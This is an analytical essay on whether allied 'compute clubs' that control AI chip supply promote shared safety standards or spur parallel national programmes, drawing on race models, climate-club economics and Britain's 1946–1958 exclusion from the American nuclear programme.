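# Allied compute clubs and AI safety: shared standards or parallel national programmes

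## What a compute club is and how to judge one

A compute club is a group of governments that share access to advanced computer chips, data centres or AI models and limit access for outsiders. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Governments seldom call such a group a club. They sign declarations or coordinate their export controls, which are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The most prominent current example is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, in *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

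Governments form compute clubs for reasons of security and trade, and a club may or may not also make AI safer. The most serious dangers come from frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Someone may use one to attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, or its developers may lose control of it. Members of a club might use their joint position to agree on how to test and secure such models. But the club might also contribute to a race in which developers gain by cutting safety work to be first.

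### Chips as a point of control

A developer trains an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on data. More calculations have generally produced more capable models, so frontier developers buy or rent tens of thousands of chips. Data and algorithms matter too, but governments find them much harder to police. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) attributes this difference to four properties of chips. Chips are detectable, because a data centre full of them fills a large site and draws as much electricity as a town. They are excludable, because a chip's holder can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, very few firms supply them.

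For a club, that scarcity of suppliers matters most. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Nvidia does not make its own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes virtually every leading AI chip, and it depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Two South Korean firms and one American firm lead in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that the United States and friendly countries also control many of the lesser-known materials and tools in the supply chain. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts the share of the United States and its democratic allies at more than 90% of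 the supply chain's total value.

Each of these firms answers to a government. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all block sales to the same customer, that customer has almost no other suppliers. American law also covers some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build abroad with American technology. A handful of allied governments can therefore do much to decide who trains frontier models, provided they agree.

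The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries, including American allies, share less than a fifth. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

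Smugglers still get chips past the barrier, though. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese developers have also kept producing models despite the scarcity. Stanford HAI counted 30 notable models from China in 2025 and 50 from the United States, though "notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Control over chips limits the scale of a rival's AI development more reliably than it prevents that development.

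### What members share and what they forbid

Members of a club can share chips, access to models, or information about safety, and a government that shares one may well withhold another.

- **Chips:** Noetra, a Japanese initiative that builds AI models for robots and factories, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors.
- **Model access:** Washington decides which NATO allies may use the most cyber-capable AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.
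- **Safety information:** one member's testers might warn another's that a new model can help a novice to make a pathogen.

Safety information directly improves the recipient's safety work, while chips and model access give a government a benefit it could lose, and so a reason to follow the club's rules.

A club's rules are either denial rules or safety norms. A denial rule covers what members will not supply to outsiders and places no requirements on members' own development. The members of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls in the Cold War, adopted denial rules when they agreed on goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. A safety norm is a rule or shared expectation about how members themselves test, secure, release or report on AI or, in older cases, another dangerous technology. An example would be every member requiring its developers to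 test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release.

Some arrangements fall between the two. A supplier condition is a requirement that a buyer must meet, such as inspection or physical security, before a supplier will sell. It regulates the buyer's conduct but not the supplier's. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that governments apply this approach to AI by making chip exports depend on safety conditions. American export controls already grant access conditionally, so this would require little legal change.

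Export control coordination tends to produce denial rules because of the reasons countries coordinate. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives two. Countries want to keep a buyer refused by one of them from getting the same goods from another, and to keep their exporters from losing business to foreign competitors who are freer to sell. Neither reason requires a member to look inside its own laboratories. Members usually agree on a control list of items to put under export control, many of them dual-use (having both civilian and military uses). They then harmonise, meaning they adopt the same rule in their national law or practice. A harmonised list can look like a shared standard from outside even when no member has changed how it builds anything.

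### Two hypotheses

Under the shared-standards hypothesis, governments that trust one another and control the supply of chips can agree on safety standards and make access to chips depend on meeting them. O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, has set out the clearest version. It starts from the problem that each state may be tempted to loosen its AI laws to attract capital and talent, which would increase the risk to every state if they all did it. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a consistent standard, share the benefits of AI widely, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. A central body would publish the standards, members would write them into national law, and inspectors and fellow members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

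*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar design based on nuclear precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation, and the United States and its allies might train frontier models in a joint project. Belfield acknowledges that the design assumes capability will keep rising with compute. If better algorithms let developers reach the frontier with far fewer chips, a threat to withhold chips would be much weaker.

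O'Keefe concedes a further weakness. The scheme works best when private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that regards AI as a matter of national security may regulate its own leading companies leniently. Expulsion is also a weak threat against the member that supplies the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the United States has the most frontier development to regulate and is also the member the others would find hardest to do without.

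A looser version of the hypothesis is popular in the industry. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued in *2028 AI leadership* that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and can shape the rules and norms for AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a democratic coalition that shares supply chains and denies adversaries access, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic stands to gain commercially if its Chinese competitors run short of chips, so its argument calls for some caution. The argument also has a gap, because democracies could use the rule-making power their lead gives them to write only denial rules.

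The parallel-programmes hypothesis starts from the risk of depending on another government for access, which that government can withdraw. Brookings noted that governments can restrict access, revoke licences and pressure companies. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user until Washington lifted the controls. A government that fears such a decision has reason to want sovereign AI, meaning models or compute that it can use without another government's permission. It may then start a parallel programme, a separate national effort to build a technology that a partner already has. South Korea is paying rival domestic consortia to build large general-purpose models. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money.

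These programmes are only partly parallel. Noetra's models will be Japanese but its processors will be American, so Washington keeps control of the hardware. Brookings urged Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool their efforts while avoiding both autarky and a break with the United States. This suggests that dependence on the United States could also lead to a second club.

The hypothesis also depends on outsiders. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips to Chinese buyers strengthens their incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, and that if they succeeded, nobody could use chips to govern AI across both supply chains. Rivalry may then crowd out safety inside the club, because a government that believes an adversary is close behind will see testing as a delay. The strength of that pressure depends on conditions set out in formal models of races. The Toda Peace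 Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* also objects on principle, arguing that democracies owe their standing as rule-makers to rules that others can help write, and that the risks of frontier AI cross a coalition's borders.

Both hypotheses could hold at once. A club might raise standards among its members while driving an excluded state to build faster, or it might do neither.

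### Four questions for every case

Because the two effects can come apart, a single verdict of success or failure would hide most of what matters. Four questions separate them:

1. Did members adopt a common rule?
2. Did the rule bind their own conduct, or only their sales to outsiders?
3. Did they share information in practice?
4. Did anyone start a parallel programme because of the club, and would they have done so anyway?

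A common rule has to show in what members require or do at home. A communiqué promising cooperation is not enough. If the rule covers only sales, it is a denial rule, and the case does not support the shared-standards hypothesis, however faithfully members followed the rule.

For information sharing, the words "in practice" matter because a promise to share is easy to make. Good evidence would be a test result, incident report or design that another government received and could use. Secrecy can hide such evidence. CoCom's members kept its workings largely out of public view, so a thin record does not prove that they shared little.

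The hardest question is whether excluding countries from a club causes them to build parallel programmes. After Washington barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, critics pointed to Huawei's progress as proof that the controls were speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency. Others replied that Beijing had been working towards self-sufficiency long before. Both may be right, since exclusion can accelerate a programme that already exists. It helps to know whether the money and the decision came before or after the exclusion, what reasons officials gave one another at the time, and whether comparable countries that kept their access built the same thing anyway.

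### What historical cases can and cannot prove

There are only eight cases to compare. Five are older regimes covering nuclear technology, computers and other dual-use goods, and three are AI arrangements from 2024 to 2026. They differ in too many ways for statistics to be useful. Governments also tend to form clubs with governments they already trust, and these partners might have settled on similar safety rules anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the club. One well-documented case can still show that a mechanism has operated, or disprove a claim that exclusion always, or never, leads to a rival programme, but it can't show how likely the same outcome is for AI.

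The technologies differ as well. Sastry and colleagues, who compared chips with uranium in some detail, also listed where the comparison fails. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards and inspectors can detect it, but chips have no such signature. The greater difference is in model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, and so without most of the chips. A stolen nuclear weapon design was less useful, because knowing how to build a bomb has often not been enough to produce one. An AI club is therefore more exposed to theft and leaks than the nuclear regimes were.

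In other respects an AI club has more leverage than the older clubs. Belfield noted that each dual-use item on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A firm that sells a machine tool also loses control of it once the buyer has installed it, whereas a data centre owner who rents out chips can end the arrangement in an afternoon. On balance, an AI club can probably apply more pressure than the older cases suggest, but that pressure will probably keep a capability from spreading for less time.

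Being denied access also harms an outsider more in AI than in nuclear technology. O'Keefe observed that AI models have a much wider range of harmless and beneficial uses than highly enriched uranium, so a country cut off from chips loses medical, industrial and scientific tools as well as any military ones, and has more reason to build its own. Nuclear inspectors also took decades to work out their methods. The oldest of the three AI arrangements is only about two years old, so it is too early to tell whether the national programmes that governments have announced since will ever train a frontier model.

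## When a club should raise safety and when it should speed a race

A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety work. A club can change how close the rival is and how much each side fears losing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. The model is older than today's AI industry and its numbers are not real-world measurements, but it separates effects that people tend to confuse when they argue about clubs.

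### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

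The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not care who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. How safe can the leader afford to be? That depends on when the follower would rather cut corners and overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

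s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader gains nothing from extra risk, so it raises its safety level to the limit, which is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the top team when capabilities are public.

At that point the follower's safety level is exactly Δ below the leader's. The leader has used its whole lead for precautions, and any more caution would let the follower win. The derivation also depends only on the follower's enmity. The original model gives every team the same enmity, e, but if the teams differed, the leader's safety would depend on how much the follower dreads losing. For an American-led club, Beijing's view of an American victory would matter more than Washington's view of a Chinese one.

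### Pooling, enmity and an excluded ally

Suppose an American-led project has a capability of 0.9 and an outside rival has 0.7, a lead of 0.2. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Different choices about a club change that risk.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No club | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Allies pool resources and double the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
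| The same pooling, but the rival's enmity rises to 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| An excluded ally's own programme halves the original lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Pooling doubles safety in the second row, but in the third row the rival's alarm at the pooling cancels the gain. Pooling helps only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. In the last row, the ally starts a parallel programme and reaches a capability of 0.8, which makes it the closest follower, though it is friendlier than the original rival. If exclusion also raised the ally's enmity to 1.0, safety would drop to 0.1.

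The last row also works in reverse. If the ally already has a programme at 0.8, admitting it to a joint project removes the closest follower and restores the lead of 0.2, even if the joint project is no more capable than the American one was alone. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers. They also suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

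### What the result depends on

Several assumptions carry these numbers, and some of them fit governments badly.

In the model, a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one, so a leader loses nothing by using its lead to improve safety. But governments may value the lead itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A government that believes this will want to keep much of its lead, so a bigger lead would improve safety less than the formula implies.

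*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, whoever causes it. If an accident mainly hurt the country that caused it, the follower would have more to lose by overtaking recklessly, and the leader could be more careful. In the race described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the first to finish gains a large advantage and a catastrophe hits all players, they keep racing however large the catastrophe would be.

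The model also treats capabilities as fixed. A real outsider that loses access to chips can spend more on making its own, so the lead a club gains by denying access may shrink later. The teams in the model cannot make binding agreements either, although the three researchers note that agreements could move them to a safer outcome. A club whose members inspect one another would be such an agreement, so the model represents a club's effect on outsiders better than what its members do for one another.

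Even so, developers describe the same problem. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Amodei and other signatories said in a July 2026 statement that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

### More teams and more information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always increases the danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum. If that maximum and enmity are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more entrants. Governments can hardly count on such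 conditions, so each parallel programme would ordinarily increase the danger by adding a team.

In the model, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams and the same settings as before, the average chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either capability and 67% when both teams know both. When enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is zero if neither team knows either capability, 42% if both know both, and 56% if each knows only its own. So once fairly friendly teams know their own capability, openness can be safer than secrecy.

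This seems awkward for the shared-standards hypothesis, which counts shared information as a benefit, but the information in the model is about how strong the teams are. Governments in a club might instead share safety techniques, such as a method for testing an AI model or a fix for a known flaw. If a new technique halved how much precautions slow both teams, the same algebra would put the leader's safety in the first row of the table at 0.8 instead of 0.4, with no change in the lead or in enmity. Sharing such techniques could therefore raise safety as much as doubling the lead would, without giving outsiders a new reason for alarm.

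### Why a voluntary club stays weak

Governments that agree on a safety norm still have to keep to it when doing so becomes expensive, and the best-known analysis of that problem comes from climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while the benefit spreads over the whole world, so each country does best if the others cut and it does not. Economists call this free-riding. The American economist William Nordhaus blamed it for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Countries left once cuts became costly, and "there were no penalties for dropping out", he said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014).

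In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled how penalties on non-participants affect climate coalitions. Without penalties, he found that only coalitions making minimal emissions cuts were stable. Small trade penalties, such as a low tariff on all goods from non-participants, made a large coalition with deep cuts stable.

An invented example shows how a small penalty from each member can persuade a country to join a club. Ten countries consider a rule that costs each follower 10 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 3. If everyone follows the rule, each pays 10 and receives 30. But a country that drops out saves 10 and loses only 3, so every country gains 7 by leaving. Now let each member charge each outsider 1 in tariffs. An outsider facing five members pays 5, which is less than the 7 it gains, so it stays out. An outsider facing eight pays 8, so joining is cheaper. The tariffs work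 only if the club has enough members.

A compute club can refuse to sell chips to non-members, where a climate club would charge them a tariff. Because there are so few chip suppliers, refusing to sell has large advantages over a low tariff. It is a much harsher penalty, and it works without a critical mass of members.

The penalty also has weaknesses. A country can in time escape it by building its own chips, which would not remove a tariff. Better algorithms weaken the penalty too, so *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats export restrictions on compute as a way to gain time. It proposes that democracies make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards, with border measures against uncertified AI services. An excluded country would find it harder to replace rich customers than to replace a chip supplier.

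A country can escape Nordhaus's penalty by cutting emissions. Similarly, a chip penalty promotes safety only if an outsider can escape it by behaving more safely. Supplier conditions in nuclear trade work this way, because a buyer that accepts inspection can buy. The American chip tiers of 2025, however, sorted countries largely by their political relationship with Washington. If adopting safety rules would not get a government into the club, the prospect of membership gives it no reason to adopt them.

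### Three designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the clearest way for outsiders to join. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify states instead of individual firms or AI projects. Each certified state would apply minimum standards through its own regulators. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that deal with civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

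The proposal's cleverest feature is that a state could lose its own certificate if it failed to enforce the trade limits. Enforcement costs money, so each member would otherwise rather leave it to others. Under this rule, a government that wanted to go easy on an uncertified partner would need many others to do so at the same time, so the free-riding problem would hinder leniency instead of enforcement.

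National regulators would deal with local firms, so states with frontier developers would not have to admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories. This makes joining easier, but the system then relies heavily on regulators who may want to protect their own industry. The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and military arms control to move more slowly. If governments start to race through projects they directly control, the regime will not cover those projects.

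Belfield's plan would let only certified countries import advanced chips. Inside the club, it would also stop companies that refused oversight from accumulating the chips for a frontier training run. Oversight would tighten in stages. Companies would first have to notify the government before a large training run, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. The plan also includes data-centre audits and independent tests before release.

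Belfield's joint project, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies at highly secure sites, would start with a pilot, increase investment if the pilot worked, and then absorb the remaining projects. In the race model, this is a merger that brings in the ally that would otherwise be excluded and reduces the number of teams. Belfield argues that such a project would be less adversarial than national or corporate ones. But the plan leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase, so rivals would face a single, better-funded opponent for years, and their enmity might well rise before anyone negotiated with them.

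Amodei set out the details of his coalition of democracies in a June 2026 essay. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. Under his model, those rules would require independent testing of powerful AI systems for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would let governments block a release. The coalition would admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and would make clear what countries would lose by staying outside. This has the main parts of a Nordhaus club: a benefit, a penalty and an entry requirement that members must also meet. But each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei does not say who would check that members comply.

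His later essays fill part of that gap and change the emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Afterward, or at the same time, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

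The most recent statement, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), keeps the three steps and adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Amodei still wants to maintain export controls while pursuing coordination with China. He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

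In the race model, this means using denial to preserve a lead and then using the lead to take more time on safety. The formula supports that strategy if the leader actually uses its lead this way and if denial does not raise the follower's enmity as fast as it lengthens the lead, but critics doubt that either condition holds.

### Does race talk delay safety rules?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing by two priorities, avoiding rules that slow one's own frontier development and trying to slow one's competitors. A denial rule serves the second priority without conflicting with the first, but a safety norm violates the first. So a government with a racing outlook would want a compute club whose only rules were denial rules.

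Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this outlook has already taken hold. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and cites US Vice-President JD Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Abiri rejects the belief's assumptions that speed produces a durable lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and an unregulated race puts tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons within reach of every adversary.

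The evidence for these points is uneven. A gap in test scores can close while a gap in compute stays open, and compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation comes from environmental policy, which may transfer poorly to AI. If Abiri's figures are right and leads last only months, leaders have little time to give up for safety, so the race model predicts less caution from them, even though Abiri is right that they gain little from sacrificing safety.

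Amodei argues that a coalition can slow down and keep its lead if it also keeps chips from its rivals. He thinks slowing down for a year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He fears a Chinese lead and still asks for binding rules at home, so the race framing does not force anyone to deregulate. But he runs a company and cannot bind a government. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. Those questions matter because officials who have never said how large a lead is enough can always decide that it is too early to slow down.

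### The states outside the coalition

The other criticism concerns membership. Jordan Ryan, in the Toda Peace Institute critique, argues that any serious system for managing AI risk needs verification, and that inspectors must have access to the places where the risks are. A coalition of trusted governments can inspect its own members' laboratories, which are probably the ones it worries about least. The nuclear treaties and inspections included rivals as well as friends. Ryan also notes that developing countries, with weaker health systems and cyber defences, are among the most exposed to AI risks but appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits. He wants a United Nations process on verification and a certifying body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition.

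Supporters of a smaller start have two replies. Amodei writes that ideally the whole world would join, and that the coalition would grow as countries accepted its standards. Trager and colleagues argue that a small group may be the only way to get an early agreement, and that it could push a larger group to agree, because the holdouts would know the small regime would go ahead without them.

Ryan concedes that verification is hard. In 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. The episode is also a warning about small coalitions, since the United States would lead the club in Belfield's plan and supply most of the compute in Amodei's.

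China's response to Amodei's September essay partly shows how the excluded rival would react. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times complained that he wanted cooperation and containment at once. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter to The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which hostile portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats.

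These are weak measures of hostility. A government gives up nothing by issuing a rebuke, and the letter's author admits that the study covered the public and not the leaders who decide. Beijing and Washington have also cooperated narrowly on AI incidents with the chip controls still in place. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting them, which Amodei welcomed in November.

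## Britain's exclusion from the American nuclear programme, 1946–1958

Britain was once in a similar position to the excluded ally in the race model. It helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, lost access to American weapons research in 1946, built its own bombs, and regained access in 1958. Ministers and officials recorded their reasons for building the bombs in enough detail to test whether the exclusion caused the British programme.

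### From a joint project to a closed one

Winston Churchill, the wartime prime minister, authorised work on an atomic bomb in 1941, after a report found it scientifically feasible, according to the UK government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*. Progress was slow, and in July 1942 the minister Sir John Anderson told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would have little left to contribute unless it soon merged its project with the American one. Churchill and President Roosevelt agreed on a merger in 1943, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that produced the bomb. Many worked at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, but American officials kept the British out of the plutonium factories.

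Brown recounts that the American, British and Canadian governments still planned to exchange scientific information after the war. Congress ended those plans in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing nuclear information with any foreign government, including close allies.

*What's the Context?* (2022), by the UK government's own historians, gives several American motives for excluding Britain. The Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union, and the armed forces wanted exclusive control of any weapons. Some Republicans wanted to discredit the late President Roosevelt's secret wartime agreements. Earlier in 1946, a spy scandal in Canada had exposed a British atomic scientist as a Soviet agent. American officials knew that British scientists were going home with what they had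 learned, which made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb. They saw no American interest in helping it.

Some exchange of information continued. In January 1948 Britain let the United States take all the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, plus part of the British stockpile if needed. In return the two governments agreed to share information in nine areas, including health and safety, reactor design and the detection of distant nuclear explosions, but not weapon design. The United States could evidently share some safety knowledge without giving up the secrets it most wanted to keep, and it did so when Britain had something to trade.

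### Did exclusion cause the British bomb?

On 8 January 1947 a small committee of ministers decided that Britain would develop atomic weapons. The committee met only once, without the ministers in charge of spending. The order of events suggests that the McMahon Act drove the decision. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, had spent more than a year pressing President Truman for cooperation and had received little but soothing replies. In November 1946 he wrote to his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, that the Americans should not think "we cannot get on without them". Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, concluded that Britain had to make the weapon itself to be sure of atomic protection. NATO, which committed the United States to Europe's defence, was not founded until 1949.

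Other records show that ministers were heading towards a bomb before Congress acted. Attlee set up a ministerial committee on atomic matters in August 1945, a year before the act, and the historian Peter Hennessy found an "atomic bias" in its deliberations from the start. In November 1945 Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. Status mattered too. Sir Michael Perrin, an official who worked on the programme, remembered Bevin saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it," though he told the story on television 35 years later and the minutes record Bevin's views in more measured terms. A minister who wanted a British bomb for status would have wanted one even if the Americans had kept sharing.

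The second reading explains the decision better. The UK government historians describe the January meeting as formalising what many people had assumed since the bombing of Japan. The McMahon Act also shut out Canada, the third partner in the wartime project, but Canada never built a bomb. Exclusion therefore did not push every capable ally into a weapons programme, and Britain had strong reasons of its own for starting one.

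Exclusion meant that Britain had to build alone, using what its scientists already knew or could work out. The engineer Christopher Hinton, who built its nuclear plants, thought this was no bad thing because the McMahon Act would make the British "think for themselves". The act also prevented ministers from considering a guaranteed share of American weapons in return for a smaller British effort. Attlee's remark to Bevin suggests that he might have refused such a deal.

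### What repeating the work cost

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, seven years after the Americans and three after the Soviet Union. Within a month the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Churchill, prime minister again, had expected the British test to persuade Washington to resume cooperation, but one American congressman said exchanging atomic information with Britain would be "trading a horse for a rabbit".

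The Cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too. Britain's first attempts in the Pacific, in mid-1957, produced less than a third of the expected explosive power, but later tests in the series succeeded. When specialists from the two countries compared designs in September 1958, the Americans judged that Britain's hydrogen bombs matched what the United States had known in about 1954 or 1955, which put Britain three or four years behind after twelve years of near-separation.

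Britain decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, but after four years of working alone it had none ready for its bombers. Sharing with the United States shortened the remaining work. Britain decided in September 1958 to adopt an American hydrogen warhead and had it in service in 1961.

The cost in money is harder to establish. Attlee's ministers approved the programme knowing that the country's finances were desperate and that they could not afford it. Later prices hint at what access would have saved. Britain began to exchange plutonium for American enriched uranium, which American plants produced more cheaply. When the United States agreed in 1962 to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles, it added only 5% for research and development. That charge was for missiles, not warheads, but a country repeating the work would have paid the full cost of research and development.

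Even the 1958 agreement left some duplication in place. An MP complained to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that Britain would still have the expense of making its own warheads, and Macmillan replied that American law still did not permit the transfer of complete weapons (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, 1958).

### Violet Club

In 1958 the Royal Air Force received Violet Club, Britain's first high-yield bomb, as a stopgap until a hydrogen bomb was ready. It was dangerous to handle because its core contained so much nuclear material that a crash or fire that crushed it could start a chain reaction. To prevent this, engineers filled the hollow centre with steel balls, which ground crews had to remove before take-off. The bomber would then have carried a live weapon that it could not safely jettison or bring home.

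*Violet Club*, published by LABRATS, a British group for nuclear test veterans, includes declassified minutes about the bomb collected by Brian Burnell, who worked on it as a junior design engineer. The bomb's designers at Aldermaston, the atomic weapons laboratory, told the Air Staff they were "almost completely sure" that the balls would prevent a nuclear explosion, but could not guarantee it without a trial. The RAF stored only one bomb in each building and, with one exception, kept assembled bombs off public roads. In January 1959 Bomber Command's director of operations wrote, "We want a better safety device."

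RAF officers also complained that Violet Club was less powerful than Aldermaston had promised and disrupted their plans to disperse aircraft in a crisis. Their objections combined these grievances with fear of an accident, but the grievances don't easily explain the designers' own doubt. The RAF had accepted the bomb on the understanding that a version with a better safety device would follow in about a year, but that version never came. The RAF instead moved the same warheads into a newer casing, added 32 more, and kept them until 1963.

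The British safety device is limited evidence that separation caused the danger, because American designers had used a similar one in a large bomb they tested in 1952. The British were repeating a stage their former partner had already passed through. The specialists' meeting of September 1958 provides better evidence. The Americans noted there that the British had done little work on making their weapons one-point safe, meaning that a weapon produces no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire. Partners can share this kind of safety knowledge, but American law had largely prevented it for twelve years.

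Haste also played a part. The military chiefs wanted a megaton-range bomb at once, and Britain had rushed before. The RAF received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, more than a year before it had a bomber to carry them, and the Air Ministry accepted that they had entered service early for political reasons. A government in such a hurry might have cut corners even with American drawings. Britain's separation from the American programme probably made Violet Club worse than it needed to be, but the RAF accepted the weapon because it wanted one urgently.

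The replacement was Red Snow, a British version of an American hydrogen warhead. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, quotes the weapons laboratory's account of the change in Arms Control Wonk's *Britain's Independent Deterrent* (2008). The equivalent British device needed more nuclear tests, but Britain had agreed with Washington and Moscow to pause testing. Parts of the American design did not meet the requirements of the Ordnance Board, the British body that checked munitions. Engineers modified the warhead and ran trials in Australia, after which it no longer fitted the American casing.

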